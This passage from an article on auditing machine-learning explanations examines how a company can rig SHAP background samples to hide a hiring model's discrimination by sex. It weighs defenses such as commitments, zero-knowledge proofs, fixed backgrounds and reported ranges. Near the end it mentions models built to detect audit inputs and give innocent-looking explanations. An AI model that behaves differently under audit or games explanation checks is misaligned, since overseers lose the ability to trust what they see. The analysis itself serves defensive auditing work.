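For certificates of privacy, Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their own record with a personal digital key, which would stop a company from duplicating records. Signatures would also make it harder to pass off invented applicants as real, but they wouldn't reveal that the company had left out real ones. The company could also commit to applications as they arrive, before it has trained the model and can tell which records have convenient attributions.

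Nobody appears to have tested auditor-drawn or committed samples against the reweighting attack. The case for them is mostly mathematical, so it doesn't depend much on such a test. If the data is genuine and the draw is random, the company can't influence the sampling error.

### Proofs of the calculation

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party show that a calculation is correct without revealing the private data that went into it. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) applies this to explanations. A bank first commits to its model and its explanation settings. Each customer then receives a prediction, an explanation and a proof that the committed model produced both.

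This system uses LIME with artificial points scattered around the customer's own data, so it needs no background records. To keep the bank from choosing convenient points, the bank commits to one random number, the customer supplies another, and the sum of the two determines the points. For small neural networks with two layers of 16 units, the standard version took at most about 1.5 minutes to produce a proof and 0.12 seconds to check it. The proof was no larger than 13 kilobytes.

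This kind of proof is valuable to a customer who can't run the model. It would add nothing to the audit of Laberge and colleagues, where the auditor runs SHAP independently and gets correct values, but for a manipulated sample of men. To block the attack, the proof would also have to show that the background was drawn from the committed data using the public seed. Even then, it wouldn't prove that the committed data represents the real applicants.

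Later work on Shapley values has similar limits. *Verified SHAP* (2026) computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on a neural network's exact attributions, but only for a given background. *ZK-Value* (2026) uses zero-knowledge proofs to verify Shapley values, but these values measure the worth of each training record, not of each feature.

Arc, presented in *Holding Secrets Accountable* by Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024), is the existing system closest to a real defense. Several computers jointly calculate SHAP values on data that none of them can read. The background is the entire training set, so the company can't pick a favorable sample. Cryptographic commitments tie this background to the data that trained the model.

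This takes a lot of computation, because the computers have to run the model on every training record for every combination of features they test. With the 48,842 records of the Adult census data and 1,000 combinations, one explanation would take about 49 million runs, all under encryption-like protection. Tree models allow shortcuts, and Jetchev and Vuille's *XorSHAP* (2023) privately explained 100 predictions of a 60-tree model with 100 features in 7.5 minutes. Arc also requires at least one of the computing parties to be honest, and its fastest versions require an honest majority. Lycklama and colleagues measured Arc's speed but did not test it against a company that supplies a biased training set.

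### Fixing the background by rule

A regulator could specify the background data before the audit, for example as all men who applied in the past year. The company then cannot choose which records to include, provided the auditor can check that the list is complete. The main drawbacks are that the explanations take longer to compute and the company must share more records.

Hentschel proposes a more specialized rule for explaining why a model gave a particular output instead of its average output. The background should consist of real records whose outputs are close to that average. The accompanying software takes a fixed number of records with outputs nearest the average, then shifts this window of records slightly until their mean output matches the average as closely as possible.

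The first example is an artificial model with the output (*x*₁ − 1)² + *x*₂, where the inputs are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 2, but the average input (0, 0) gives an output of 1. The table shows each feature's attribution, averaged over a million explained records.

| Background | Mean output | Attribution of *x*₁ | Attribution of *x*₂ |
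|---|---|---|---|
| The average input | 1.00 | 1.07 | 0.00 |
| One artificial point with an average output | 2.00 | 1.68 | −1.62 |
| 100 random records | 2.17 | −0.15 | 0.04 |
| 101 real records with outputs near the average | 2.00 | 0.62 | −0.56 |

With the whole population as the background, both averages would be zero. They are far from zero under Hentschel's rule because, in this model, records with average outputs have unusually high values of *x*₂. Hentschel reasonably presents this as the answer to a different question. But an auditor who wants to divide the gap between women and men needs all the men in the background, not just those with average outputs.

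The rule's clearest advantage is stability. When Hentschel redrew random backgrounds of about the same size, each average attribution varied by about 13% of its typical size. In the second example, a neural network classified 1,797 small images of handwritten digits. Random backgrounds of 100 images changed the attributions by about 10%, and two runs shared about 92% of the ten most important pixels. The new rule eliminated this variation because the same data and model always give the same background, so a company could no longer rerun an explanation until it got one it liked.

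These examples test stability, not resistance to an adversary, and a company would still have several ways to exploit the rule. In the hiring example, all 1,000 men have an output of 0.6, so they are equally close to the men's average. If the background holds only 100 of them, the rule doesn't determine which 100, and the company could choose men like A. More generally, the rule selects people only by their outputs, and the reweighting attack exploits differences between people with similar outputs.

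The neutral level is another opening, since Hentschel also allows levels other than the average, such as a decision threshold. Take the broader background with equal numbers of four kinds of men, and the woman with neither a qualification nor a referral:

| Neutral level | Men in the background | Attribution of sex | Total to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | D (neither) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | A and B (one or the other) | −0.1 | −0.4 |
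| 1.0 | C (both) | −0.2 | −0.8 |

An auditor would notice if a company set the level at 0.2, because that would leave no gap to explain, but real models allow many choices that are less obvious. The company could also tamper with the source data. If it left out the B men, the average output of the rest would still be 0.6 and the rule would select only A men, so sex would always get an attribution of zero. The regulator would therefore have to specify the level, the background size, the source data and how to break ties.

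### Backgrounds made of counterfactuals

Some methods generate the reference records instead of selecting them. Hentschel reports that Izzo and colleagues (2021) compare each person with a single artificial point on the boundary between acceptance and refusal. Albini and colleagues (2022) use a set of counterfactuals, which are altered versions of the person's record that would change the decision. With either method, the company has no pool of real people to reweight.

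Suppose the hiring company accepts anyone with an output of at least 0.6. For the woman with neither a qualification nor a referral, the smallest change that would get her hired is gaining a qualification. Compared with a hypothetical woman who differs only in having a qualification, she gets an attribution of −0.4 for qualification and 0 for sex. This comparison is useful to her because it shows how she could get hired, but an auditor can't use it to check for discrimination.

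A woman who already has a referral could reach 0.6 either by gaining a qualification or by being a man. The attribution of sex is 0 in the first case and −0.4 in the second. If the program generates only changes that a person can make, sex will never appear in an explanation. A company that designs this program may have even more control than one that selects the men.

### Reporting a range

An auditor who has to accept the company's sample can still report how wrong it might be. The auditor computes the per-record attribution ψⱼ of every man it received, then finds the lowest and highest averages possible if the true weights ω′ differ from the sample's weights ω by at most a chosen distance ε:

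$$L(\varepsilon)=\min_{\omega'}\sum_j\omega'_j\psi_j,\qquad U(\varepsilon)=\max_{\omega'}\sum_j\omega'_j\psi_j,\qquad d_{TV}(\omega,\omega')\le\varepsilon$$

ε is the share of the weight that may have moved. The auditor can find the lowest and highest possible averages by sorting the records by attribution. For the lowest, the auditor moves a share ε of the weight from the records with the highest attributions to the record with the lowest. For the highest, the auditor does the reverse.

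The next table applies this to the original hiring example, where the per-record attribution is 0 for A men and −0.2 for B men. The true attribution is −0.1.

| Share of weight that may have moved | Honest sample (50 A, 50 B) | Manipulated sample (90 A, 10 B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | −0.02 |
| 10% | −0.12 to −0.08 | −0.04 to 0 |
| 20% | −0.14 to −0.06 | −0.06 to 0 |
| 40% | −0.18 to −0.02 | −0.10 to 0 |

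The manipulated range includes the true value only when the auditor allows for 40% of the weight having been moved, which is exactly how much the company moved. The auditor cannot know this figure, and if it guesses 10%, it gets a reassuring range that excludes the true value.

A company that sent only A men would do even better, since every per-record attribution would be zero and the range would have no width at any distance. The auditor can partly fix this because it can run the model on any input. It can invent a man with a referral, compute his attribution of −0.2 and include him in the calculation with a starting weight of zero. Allowing for a distance of 40% then gives a range of −0.08 to 0. With dozens of features, a search for such men may produce combinations of features that no real person could have, making the range much too wide.

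The auditor already has everyone's outputs and can use them instead of guessing a distance. In the background with four kinds of men, a quarter have an output of 1.0, which only men with both a qualification and a referral receive. Each of their records has an attribution of −0.2. Another quarter have an output of 0.2 and an attribution of 0. The remaining half could be any mix of A and B. The attribution of sex must therefore lie between −0.15 and −0.05, whatever sample the company sends. In the simpler example, where every man has an output of 0.6, the same reasoning gives a wider range, from −0.2 to 0.

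The auditor could require the whole range to be close to zero. A model that ignores sex would still pass, because every per-record attribution is zero, even for invented men, so the range contains only zero. A model that uses sex might fail because its range is wide, even if its true attribution is small. No published experiment appears to have tested such ranges on reweighted samples.

### Would conditional values help?

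Laberge and colleagues didn't attack conditional Shapley values, so these are untested, which doesn't mean that they are safe.

They do look robust in the hiring example. To compute them, we need women in the background as well as men, so we use all 2,000 people: 1,000 women with neither a qualification nor a referral, and 1,000 men like A or B. The attributions for one of these women now add up to her output of 0.2 minus the overall average of 0.4.

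| Men in the data | Interventional attribution of sex (men only) | Conditional attribution of sex (everyone) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% A, 50% B | −0.10 | −0.111 |
| 90% A, 10% B | −0.02 | −0.104 |
| 100% A | 0 | −0.100 |

The manipulation that cuts the interventional attribution by 80% cuts the conditional one by only 6%. In two of the six orders, we learn sex first, and learning that the person is a woman lowers the expected output from 0.4 to 0.2, regardless of how many of the men are like A.

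But a second model, 0.2 + 0.4*q* + 0.4*r*, does not use sex and gives men and women the same referral bonus. No woman in this data has a referral, so the two models give every real person the same output. Conditional values depend only on the outputs of real people, so sex gets −0.111 under this model too, while its interventional attribution is correctly zero. The conditional value is hard to manipulate here because it mostly reflects the difference in outcomes between men and women, which the auditor already knew.

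With real data, the analyst usually has to estimate conditional values using a second model. If the company supplies the data for that model, its choice of data can bias the estimates too. The company might also argue for an estimation method that suits it.

### Defenses against deceptive models

An auditor can counter a model that uses Slack and colleagues' detector by making the composite records more realistic, or by checking whether the model treats them differently from real people's records. Commitments like those of Yadav and colleagues also stop a company from using one model for decisions and another for explanations.

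None of these defenses would detect a reweighted background, because the company uses the same model throughout and every record in the background belongs to a real person. The model discriminates on composite records just as it does on real people. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't stop a company from training a model to produce innocent-looking explanations. Preventing that would require a proof of how the company trained the model, but that proof wouldn't show how the company chose the background either.

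If a model gives harmless outputs for all composite records, sex will get little or no attribution even when the auditor draws every background record at random. An auditor who controls the sample therefore still has to check the model.
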